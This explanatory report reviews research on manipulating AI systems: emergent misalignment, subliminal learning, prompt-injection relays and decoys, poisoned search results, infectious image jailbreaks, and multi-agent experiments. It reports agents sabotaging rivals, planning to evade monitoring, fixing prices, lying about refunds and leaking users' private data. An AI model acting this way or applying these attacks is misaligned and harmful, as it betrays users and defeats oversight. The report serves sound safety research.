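In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were computer code with deliberate security flaws, but the model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained this way can endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. The effect became known as emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that is harmful or contrary to what a model's developers intended. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes the discovery as an accident.

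OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes that language models learn to imitate many types of people, and that training on bad code strengthens an internal pattern that belongs to a malicious type. That pattern would then affect answers on every subject. The technical paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reports the same effect in models that never had safety training, so a loss of safety training cannot be the whole cause.

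Askin and colleagues tested how harmful behaviour spreads across subjects and tasks after fine-tuning. They wrote harmful training examples for three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one combination of subject and task at a time, then tested them on all twelve. Harmful behaviour spread between subjects with little loss. It spread less well between tasks, except between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. Many earlier tests varied only the subject, so they could not have shown the weaker spread between tasks.

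The effect also depends on unexpected details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Askin and colleagues also found that almost any set of good examples brought misalignment close to zero, and their result may need the same check for answer length.

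The training data may not have to be harmful to misalign a model. *Position* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned a model on harmless aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers to the usual test questions, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used flawed code. Either harmless data can misalign a model, or the usual score picks up something else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) supports the second possibility, since a loss of ability can look like a change in behaviour when there is only a single score. A low score can also hide a large change in one behaviour. The paper therefore proposes measuring eight behaviours separately and comparing the results with those of the original model and of a similar model trained on harmless data.

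These experiments also differ from most poisoning in practice because the researchers chose every fine-tuning example. An outsider who plants pages on the web usually controls only a tiny part of a model's training data. Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow change can have broad effects, but not that a small amount of poisoned data would cause them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

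In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data looks harmless, unlike flawed code. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

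This is a case of spread, because the student model changes only if the teacher model changed first. A company that trains its model on another model's output could inherit the effects of someone else's manipulation, and its staff would see nothing wrong in the data.

However, the trait often fails to pass. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Traits passed best when the add-on was of intermediate size, and they did not pass when the researchers retrained the whole model. The best size varied by animal, and a love of dolphins did not pass at any size.

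The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before each conversation, made an even greater difference. In one test, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's model Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. With the same prompt in place after training, 97.9% of Qwen's answers to questions about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. With Qwen's default prompt, only 0.9% did, so someone who tested the model with that prompt would have missed the effect of the training.

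Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA. That may be too strong, since the effect also appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes those models. Askin and colleagues, who also used LoRA, found that misalignment passed more strongly through distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. It passed even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. Changing the data while keeping the same teacher changed the amount of misalignment, but not which tasks and subjects it affected most. A forecaster would therefore need to examine the teacher as well as the data.

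### Decoys that act after a break-in

The remaining experiments used adversarial inputs instead of poisoned training data. Mantis, the network defense made up of fake services, sends its instructions only after an AI intruder has exploited one of them. Pasquini and colleagues say Mantis waits because exploiting a weakness reveals hostile intent, and because an intruder that seems to be succeeding is easier to steer. Heckel's 2024 Cambridge thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, had already found that planted instructions could stop AI attackers.

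Pasquini and colleagues tested three open-source attack programs, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines. Each machine had a real weakness as well as the decoy. Without Mantis, the programs broke in during 60% to 100% of runs. With Mantis, they succeeded in fewer than 3%. In about 95% of runs with Mantis, it also trapped the attack program or gained access to its operator's computer.

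Most of Mantis's failures occurred because the intruder could not exploit the fake service, so it never received the instructions and sometimes moved on to the real weakness. All three machines were very easy targets because the test needed attacks that could succeed without a defense. On two harder machines, the best attack program failed in all ten attempts with no defense in place, so a test there could not show whether Mantis had prevented anything.

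The experiments did not include harmless visitors, who are safe only if they never trigger the decoy. An anonymous login to a file server triggers the most reliable decoy, and a harmless AI agent that catalogues public files might log in this way. Human visitors are at less risk because Mantis hides its instructions from them. The counterattack could also reach the wrong person, since criminals often work from hijacked computers.

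Pasquini and colleagues also did not test attackers who had adapted. They expect attackers to tell their AI agents to avoid known decoys, and argue that criminals would then need more human supervision, which would make large-scale attacks more expensive. They forecast the direction of this second-order effect but not its size. Given how much a warning helped the attacker in the Rouxii experiments, the 95% success rate may not hold against attackers who know about Mantis.

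### False facts and dead ends

AI agents tend to trust whatever their search tools return. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) exploited this trust in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* by placing a program that could alter tool results between agents and their tools. One kind of attack added false passages to the search results of an agent checking a claim. The other added fake academic papers that cited one another in a loop, so that an agent following the references would waste its limited number of steps.

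They ran about 11,000 tasks on five models and later repeated parts of the test on five newer ones. The table compares earlier and later models from the same four developers. "Misled" is the share of definite answers that were wrong when half the search results were false, and "trapped" is the share of runs that entered a loop.

| Earlier and later model | Earlier: misled | Earlier: trapped | Later: misled | Later: trapped |
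|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 25% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 58% | 95% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 | 76% | 96% | 47% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66% | 75% | 52% | 71% |

The later models from all four developers were harder to mislead, but those from two developers entered traps more often. Zhan and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict from the details of a run whether one kind of attack would succeed. When they used it on the other kind, it scored 0.55 or 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that resisting one kind of attack is a separate ability from resisting the other. They also claim that resistance to one attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other, which goes too far. Among the earlier models in the table, Claude did best on both tests and Qwen worst on both.

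A low rate of entering traps doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe. The fifth early model, Llama 3, entered only 6% of traps because it hardly ever followed references. It used its tools properly in just 8 of 450 runs and fell into the trap in 7 of them. The same problem affects Claude's apparent decline, since the earlier version entered 51% of traps in the runs where it used its tools properly.

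The AI agents gave wrong answers 55% of the time when false claims were written in the plain style of a news agency, and 42% of the time when they were written in a formal, academic style. The experimenters had expected the academic style to be the most convincing.

### Traps that cost effort

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that look for security flaws in websites. In each exercise, the agent had to find a real flaw to obtain a secret code. The trap version added one misleading item, such as a link to a fake administrator's page, and changed nothing else. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, completed 3,061 runs with traps.

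The traps usually made AI agents take longer rather than fail. Agents that still found the code typically took about 20 more turns than on the clean version. Even traps with a different purpose had this effect, such as a false page meant to make the agent accept a wrong answer. With that page present, Google's Gemma 4 still solved one exercise in all five runs, but needed about 49 turns instead of 10. On another exercise, the same page reduced DeepSeek-V4's successes from five to two.

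Fake goals and dead ends that looked promising reduced the performance of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS the most, typically cutting its successes by between half and two thirds. How often a model followed a decoy was a poor predictor of how much its performance fell.

| Model | Runs in which it followed a decoy | Success when it did | Success when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 39% | 70% | 92% |
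| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek followed decoys most often, but this did not hurt its performance. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on them, compared with about 4 for the other two. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that leaving a decoy quickly matters more than avoiding it. This is plausible, but the causation may partly run the other way, because an agent that is already struggling has more time to follow a decoy.

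The estimates are also rough, because most combinations of model, exercise and trap had only five runs. There was no comparison with harmless text of the same length. The traps were fixed, and nobody had warned the AI agents about them. A warning might reduce the damage, while traps that responded to the AI agent might increase it.

### Which effects were predictable

Knowing how a manipulation works was sometimes enough to predict the direction of an effect. Nightshade alters features that related concepts share, so damage to "puppy" follows from damage to "dog". Before testing, Shan and colleagues also expected the effects of many poisonings to add up. But they had to run the tests to learn that 300 poisoned images would spoil almost two thirds of the pictures of neighbouring concepts.

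Other effects came as a surprise. Researchers found emergent misalignment by accident, and subliminal learning has no obvious cause in the data. The finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough contradicted the common assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. Explanations for some of these effects came later, and they count as predictions only if they work on new cases. Askin and colleagues came close to testing this. They had an AI model rate how much room each question left for a harmful answer, based on the question alone. Questions with higher ratings tended to produce more misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning.

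Testing AI systems in order of relatedness, as biologists do with plants, requires knowing which kind of relatedness matters. It was mostly closeness in meaning for Nightshade, the type of task for emergent misalignment, and a shared base model for subliminal learning. Researchers had to vary several things to learn this. If Askin and colleagues had varied only the subject of their questions, they would have seen misalignment nearly everywhere and missed how much weaker it was on some tasks.

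## Experiments on groups of interacting AI agents

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time, but in many uses one agent's output becomes another's input. A test of a single agent can predict what a group will do only if it covers the inputs the agent will get from the others. Suppose an agent repeats an unsupported accusation 2% of the time when one other agent makes it, and 60% of the time when ten others do. A test with one accuser would suggest that such accusations die out almost at once, but an accusation that gained ten supporters could keep spreading through a group.

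### Attacks on a live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 AI agents. The agents ran on OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and each acted for a particular person. A timer activated them every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and transfer money. They also voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. The agents had already been conversing for weeks when the attacks began.

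In one attack, the researchers sent a single agent a message disguised as a relay game, with instructions to disclose private data from its user's wallet and pass the message on. The message went through all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed its user's data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. By then the agents had made more than 100 model calls, all charged to their users.

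The researchers also got an agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the claim wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been probing for access permissions, and an agent that objected got more downvotes than upvotes.

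A third attack took advantage of the agents' caution. The researchers used three accounts to write to an agent about the same invented audit, and each account named the other two as able to confirm it. Many agents accepted this confirmation and handed over details of private conversations. Others refused, one of them on the grounds that agreement among several accounts did not prove their authority.

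In a fourth attack, the researchers never contacted the agent that held the private data. They told a second agent that it was the first one's helper and should report back. The second agent wrote its own friendly questions, obtained a user's medical schedule and emergency contact, and passed them on. The leak is a second-order effect because it happened only after the second agent had changed its behaviour.

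A few agents developed protective habits that nobody had designed. One, given only a general instruction to protect its user's private data, gradually began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research gives no attack success rates from before and after the manifesto and had no copy of the platform without it for comparison, so the agents may have refused for other reasons. If the manifesto did cause the refusals, the attacks made the network harder to attack, because they started the discussion that led to the manifesto.

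### What single-agent tests can and cannot predict

Microsoft Research concludes that the reliability of an individual agent does not predict how a network behaves, and that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce any of these attacks. The rumour supports these conclusions better than the relay does. A tester could send the relay message to one agent many times and count how often it obeys. If it obeys 90% of the time, the message has about a 53% chance of getting through six agents in a row. Each agent passed the message to only one other, so the number of agents handling it at once could not grow. But the tester would have missed the loop back to the first agent and the resulting bill. The rumour is harder to forecast because agents respond to how many others seem to agree, so the tester would have to measure that response at many levels of support.

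Microsoft's earlier tests in a simulated marketplace had looked more reassuring. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) notes that prompt injections there often worked on GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. It contrasts this with the network, where even GPT-5 struggled. However, the network study lists only OpenAI models, so the comparison involves different models as well as different settings, and the attacks also differed. The contrast is a good reason not to assume that marketplace results will hold in a network, but it cannot show that the network caused the difference. Huang and colleagues also write that the relay message spread through more than 100 agents, whereas the original report gives the number as six.

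Their own experiment used only two agents, a buyer and a seller of coffee beans. They had an AI model invent about 30,000 bargaining tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of which had nothing to do with trade. In one tactic, the buyer cited a made-up treaty that capped the price of coffee. The seller valued each bean at $4, so selling for less was a loss. When two copies of GPT-5 bargained 1,000 times without these tactics, neither made a loss. With them, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. The models handled familiar pressure tactics well, so a tester who tried only what might fool a person would have missed the weakness, whether testing two agents or a network of them.

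In some tasks, individual performance predicts group performance. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared agents working alone with a group of 45 agents that shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents in this task did not depend on one another's work. In the code that both the group and the solo agents searched, they found flaws at a similar rate for the amount of text processed. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a forecaster could have predicted roughly how many flaws the group would find but not which ones.

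Building a computer game together was different, because one agent's changes to the code could conflict with another's. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of their proposed changes made it into the finished program. The drop was steepest for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. For these models, a trial with 10 agents would have been a poor guide to how 80 would behave.

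### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing work. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. Nobody had asked the models to manipulate each other, and a model working alone would have had no rival to manipulate. Testing one model against a scripted rival might have revealed the first act of sabotage, but probably not how the conflict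 escalated.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. But Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and they could do so faster than weaker models. Someone who depended on the shared program might already have been harmed by the time of the truce.

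The truces could also leave people who had no part in them worse off. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest between the languages. The agent using Rust, a language known for its speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favor it. The losing agents then gave up the tasks their users had set. Two of the three users would not have got what they asked for, although the outcome would look like successful cooperation to an outside observer.

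### One liar and one lone dissenter

Two other Anthropic experiments tested whether agents trust the right sources. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see, relying on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable, so it could discover the liar only by noticing contradictions. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

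In the second experiment, a group of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option. Individual agents also knew facts that should have led the group to the right one, but only if they shared those facts and the others believed them over the apparent consensus.

| Who decided | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Close to 100% |
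| Four copies of Mythos 5 | About 85% |
| Four copies of another Claude model | 17% to 36%, depending on the model |

This is the clearest evidence here that an individual test can fail to predict a group's behaviour, since the model and the facts stayed the same and only the distribution of facts among the agents changed. Most of the groups did worse than a coin toss because they followed the misleading facts their members shared. Each result comes from 400 runs.

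Making agents more sceptical of every report cannot fix both failures, because they would accept fewer lies but also reject more true reports. Suppose an agent receives reports that contradict everyone else, and that half are lies while the other half are true facts that only one source knows. If it accepts 80% of the reports without telling the two kinds apart, it accepts 80% of the lies and rejects 20% of the true reports, so it is wrong half the time. If it accepts only 30%, it accepts 30% of the lies but rejects 70% of the true reports, and is still wrong half the time. An agent that kept track of which sources had been wrong before might accept 90% of the true reports and only 20% of the lies, which would make it wrong 15% of the time.

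Anthropic points out that people have institutions for this. People who lie risk their reputations, and a court can discount testimony from someone with an interest in the case while still hearing a lone witness. Agents mostly lack anything similar. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so it is possible to improve on both, but that takes better judgement about sources and not just less trust.

If people plant enough false information to mislead AI agents, developers may make their agents more sceptical in general. A group of those agents could then ignore the one member that had correctly noticed a fault in, say, a medical order. The people harmed would have no connection with the original deception. Anthropic's experiments make each step plausible, but they did not test the whole sequence.

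### Identical agents make the same mistakes

Copies of one model often do the same thing in the same situation, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

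Similarity between agents makes extreme outcomes more likely without changing the average. Suppose a lure fools a model 10% of the time, and 30 agents run on that model. On average, it will fool three of them. The chance that it fools all 30 is practically zero if they err independently, but 10% if they always react identically. A tester who measured one agent many times would get the average right but could badly underestimate the risk of a collapse, and so fail the calibration standard for rare, severe effects.

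Similar agents can also collude without an agreement. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. A forecaster could have wrongly expected price competition to return once the agents could no longer talk.

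Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be copies of Claude. It is unclear how much more they will vary, since many companies build on the same few models.

### Training a model to resist other agents

Resistance to manipulation can have side effects. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, has models run a simulated vending machine for a year. Each model starts with $500 and negotiates by email with suppliers, some of whom are swindlers. In a competitive version, several models run rival machines. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes misconduct by the earlier Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including fixing prices with rivals, lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

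Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, released with the model, describes a likely cause of the cartels. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, then found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It removed the training for Opus 4.8. The passage does not mention cartels, so the link to them is an inference from the passage and what Andon Labs observed.

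Opus 4.8 behaved better but was easier to cheat. Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind, but the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Andon Labs also reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and often threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, is therefore not quite right that the lying, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds all disappeared once Anthropic removed the training.

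It is hard to say how much the training was responsible for. Anthropic trained the business skills and the resistance to adversaries together, so either could have caused the dishonesty. Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and its earnings depended heavily on how much it reasoned before acting.

| Model | Final balance, maximum reasoning | Final balance, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
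| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Opus 4.8 ended with 73% less money than Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning, but only 27% less at the lower reasoning setting. Andon Labs suspects that the long reasoning filled the model's working memory, which made it condense its notes more often and forget things. Part of the gap may therefore be unrelated to how well the model resists swindlers.

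Later models complicate the account further. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Anthropic may have brought back similar training, or other training may have the same effect. But a model can apparently do well without most of this misconduct. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the competitive version of the benchmark while quoting prices honestly and paying refunds, although it too joined cartels.

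If the training did cause the dishonesty, then the dishonesty is a second-order effect of manipulation, because manipulators give a developer reason to toughen its model and the tougher model then cheats honest suppliers and customers. A forecaster could have guessed from research on emergent misalignment that narrow training might have broad effects, but Anthropic discovered the dishonesty only after training the model.

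### One image that spreads through a population

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the simulation in which a doctored image reached a million AI agents. Each agent had an album of its ten most recent images and a memory of recent conversations. In every round, the agents formed random pairs. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album that suited the conversation and sent it to the other with a question about it. The other agent answered and stored the image.

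The researchers altered an image so that the agents' software would pick it whatever the conversation was about, and any agent that saw it would produce a chosen harmful output. Each agent that received the image then sent it to others. In tests with 256 agents, one of which started with the image, about nine in ten had produced the harmful output by the sixteenth round.

In the run with a million agents, nearly all were producing it after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, the researchers had started that run with the image in 1,024 albums. Their equation implies that starting from a single agent would have added about 14 rounds in the ideal case, where every transmission succeeds and no agent recovers.

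That equation is the contagion equation with the transmission term halved, because only the agent that asks the question can infect its partner. The image therefore persists only if the transmission rate β is more than twice the recovery rate γ. Gu and colleagues found that the equation fitted their simulations well, a rare case in which theory could predict the size and timing of an effect as well as its direction. However, they paired agents at random and gave them all the same model, which is almost exactly what the equation assumes.

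Even here, some outcomes were unexpected. When the researchers made the alteration to the image very small, the harmful output sometimes spread slowly, stayed rare or dropped suddenly after an initial rise. The image was still passing from agent to agent, but many carriers no longer produced the harmful output. Gu and colleagues think this happened because the conversations had drifted away from those used to design the image. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the number of carriers correctly and still been quite wrong about how much harmful output there would be.

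In the same simulation, instructions planted in plain text did not infect any agents. Two years later, a text message alone passed through six agents at Microsoft. The systems differed in many ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that newer models are better at following complicated instructions, including harmful ones. A forecast based on the 2024 result would have underestimated the risk.

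Mixing models did not stop the image either. When half the agents ran on one model and half on another, an image designed for both models reached almost every agent. A mix of models may still protect a group from an attacker who does not know which models it uses.

### A cure that spreads by the same route

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defense. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a defense that spreads through the same exchanges as the harmful image. It suits large populations in which a defender controls only a few agents; in most of the tests, the defender controlled 4 of 128.

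A defended agent takes part in conversations as usual, but a language model checks its answers for harmful content. When the check finds some, the agent makes a "cure" by altering the harmful image again or altering a harmless one. The agents' software then selects the cure over the harmful image whenever a conversation contains the harmful output, and the cure leads to normal answers. Infected agents that receive the cure recover and pass it on. Uninfected agents can receive it too, which protects them for as long as it stays in their albums.

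Wu and colleagues showed mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, the infection dies out if the cure converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones. The table gives the ranges from simulations of four versions of the attack.

| Measure | No defense | With the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share of agents misbehaving at once | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Share misbehaving in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
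| Share that had misbehaved at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

The cure eventually eliminated almost all of the infection but didn't prevent most of it, because a defended agent can respond only after encountering the harmful image. With 16 defended agents, the peak infection rate fell to about 40%.

Wu and colleagues describe the method in terms of immunity, but it is also the closest experimental parallel to releasing a control organism. In both cases, a defender introduces something in a few places, and it multiplies without further help and suppresses a harmful population by reaching the same hosts. The cure also enters the memories of agents that were never infected, whose owners may not have agreed to it. Unlike a control organism, the cure may not be permanent, because agents eventually discard it and those with small albums soon become vulnerable again.

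The researchers did test for some side effects by asking the agents ordinary questions and having GPT-4o score the answers. In a population with no infection, the defended agents made almost no difference to the scores. But few cures would have been in circulation, because defended agents release one only when they think they have found an infection. In an infected population, the scores fell sharply and then recovered as the cure spread, which is better evidence that the cure itself did not leave the agents much worse at ordinary tasks.

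They also checked whether a cure made from a harmful image restored the original content. For 200 images, answers about the original closely resembled answers about the cured version but shared almost no words with answers about the harmful version.

In a third test, the attacker responded in round 65 by reworking the cure into a new harmful image that the software would select over the cure. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. Wu and colleagues argue that the defender will always have the easier job, because a cure only has to be selected, while a harmful image must also produce a particular output. But they tested only one counterattack, so the experiment cannot show what would happen over many rounds of attack and cure. Each side would keep raising the priority of its own images, which might make ordinary images increasingly hard for the agents to retrieve.

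Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the cure cannot restore all the information that the agents lose. They also note that defended agents tended to choose the same one or two cure images, which could make conversations monotonous as those images spread, but they do not report measuring this effect. As with the gall flies, the main side effect could come from how abundant the released item becomes, even though it attacks only its intended target.

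False alarms are another possible problem. In its more sensitive setting, the check was right 89% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms about harmless content. Wu and colleagues say this matters little because so few agents run the check. However, the cure is designed to spread, so one false alarm could turn a harmless image into one the software favours in similar conversations across the whole population. Researchers could measure how far such an image travels by deliberately triggering false alarms in a longer test with no real infection.

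The experiment also took place in one closed environment and lasted at most 128 rounds. Wu and colleagues state that the method strengthens security without introducing new threats, but they did not test how the cure affects agents that store or choose images differently. A host-range test would start with those agents.

### Forecasts that researchers could check

Few of these experiments began with a recorded prediction. Gu et al. and Wu et al. derived equations for the expected outcomes, but most of the other results only describe what happened.

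The experimental conditions also limit how far the results apply to real deployments. Most groups consisted of copies of one model, and real agents are probably less alike. The runs lasted minutes to hours of real time, which was too short for developers to retrain anything or for users to switch to a rival product. The tasks were artificial, and some agents may have detected this. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation and used this to justify fixing prices.

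AI companies do not yet publish enough tests of how AI agents interact. Anderson counts only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in the documents that accompany new models, the competitive vending test and some basic tests of ability for Claude Opus 5. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to limit, but he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

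Researchers could use Microsoft's rumour to properly test whether the behaviour of single agents predicts that of a group. They could show single agents the same false claim with zero, five, twenty or forty supporters and measure how often they repeat it. From those rates they could calculate how many agents in a group of 100 should repeat the claim, and publish the forecast with a margin of error. They could then start the rumour in twenty separate copies of the platform. If the results fell outside the margin, they could test whether the agents' histories, their votes or their similarity to one another explained the difference.

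## What happened when software and AI agents interfered with other systems in practice

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help, spread through hundreds of thousands of Windows computers. Microsoft had already published a patch for the weakness that Blaster exploited, but many people had not installed it. On August 18, security companies reported a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same weakness, deleted Blaster, installed the patch and restarted the machine. Neither worm involved AI, but Welchia is closer to an organism released to control a pest than a decoy or a poisoned image is, because it reproduced by itself and nobody could call it back.

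### A worm that repaired computers

Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm, looked for new machines by sending test messages to large numbers of addresses. While Blaster searched slowly, in traffic that looked ordinary, Welchia searched so fast that it congested the networks it entered. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, judge Welchia far more disruptive than Blaster. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* instead attributes the congestion to the repair, because many PCs on one network would try to download the patch at once. Both may have happened. The security company Symantec warned, in a notice published by New Zealand's Scoop, that the search messages could greatly increase traffic, which gives some support to the first explanation.

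One of the largest networks Welchia disrupted was the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which the US Navy used for unclassified work. Accounts of the damage differ. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* reported that web service almost stopped on 50,000 PCs, which would be about half of the network, given its roughly 97,000 users. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, passed on a report that three quarters of the network was unusable. In Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003), the contractor that ran the network mentioned "intermittent problems" but no full crash.

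The Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software. It was still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused trouble, but it had planned to install the patch that same week. Welchia therefore caused an outage to deliver a patch that the Navy would have installed within days without one.

In September, Welchia reached the US State Department. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* describes how it slowed the system that embassies use to check visa applicants against lists of suspected terrorists and other offenders. The system was down for a few hours, without lasting damage. Although Welchia was apparently meant to counter Blaster, its traffic was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, according to Symantec.

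F-Secure, another security company, found an apology in Welchia's code and a note that the worm would remove itself in 2004. But the Navy's outage came within days of the first reports, more than four months before that date. An expiry date limits how long a program can do harm, but a program that spreads in hours can do most of its damage in the first week. The date also didn't prevent a new version from appearing. In early 2004, DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* described one that also cleaned up after a more recent worm, and linked it to a jump in scanning by about 70,000 machines.

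Weaver and Ellis doubt that Welchia's author meant well, because the worm also opened a backdoor on the machines it repaired. They suggest the patch may have served mainly to keep rivals out. If they are right, Welchia is weaker evidence about well-meant releases. But the congestion did not depend on the backdoor, and a well-meaning author could have made the same mistake.

### The argument over good worms

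Security researchers had argued about helpful viruses and worms for years before Welchia. Bontchev's *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* had listed objections including the loss of control after release and the difficulty of telling a good virus from a bad one. After the Navy outage, Weaver hoped the case would put an end to the idea of defensive worms, but people kept proposing them.

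Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, objects to how worms spread, regardless of what they carry. Good software distribution lets people choose what to install, stop an installation, remove it later and see what is installed where. Adding any of these features to a worm makes it spread less well. One reader replied that a good worm does no extra harm because it enters only machines that a bad worm would have entered anyway. The Navy's experience contradicts this, since its computers were protected against Blaster but vulnerable to Welchia.

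Weaver and Ellis also simulated releasing a good worm among 300,000 vulnerable machines as soon as a harmful worm had infected 30 of them. In the median run, the good worm saved fewer than 3% of the machines. This is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If both worms spread at the same rate and neither can displace the other, the harmful worm keeps its 30-to-1 lead until no vulnerable machines are left, so the good worm gets one machine in 31. Even if both worms were released at the same moment, the good worm would save only half the machines.

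The Cowpox cure did much better in its simulations because it could convert AI agents that already carried the harmful image. Weaver and Ellis think a worm could rarely do this, because attackers usually close the weakness they came in through. The success of a spreading remedy therefore depends heavily on whether it can take over already infected hosts.

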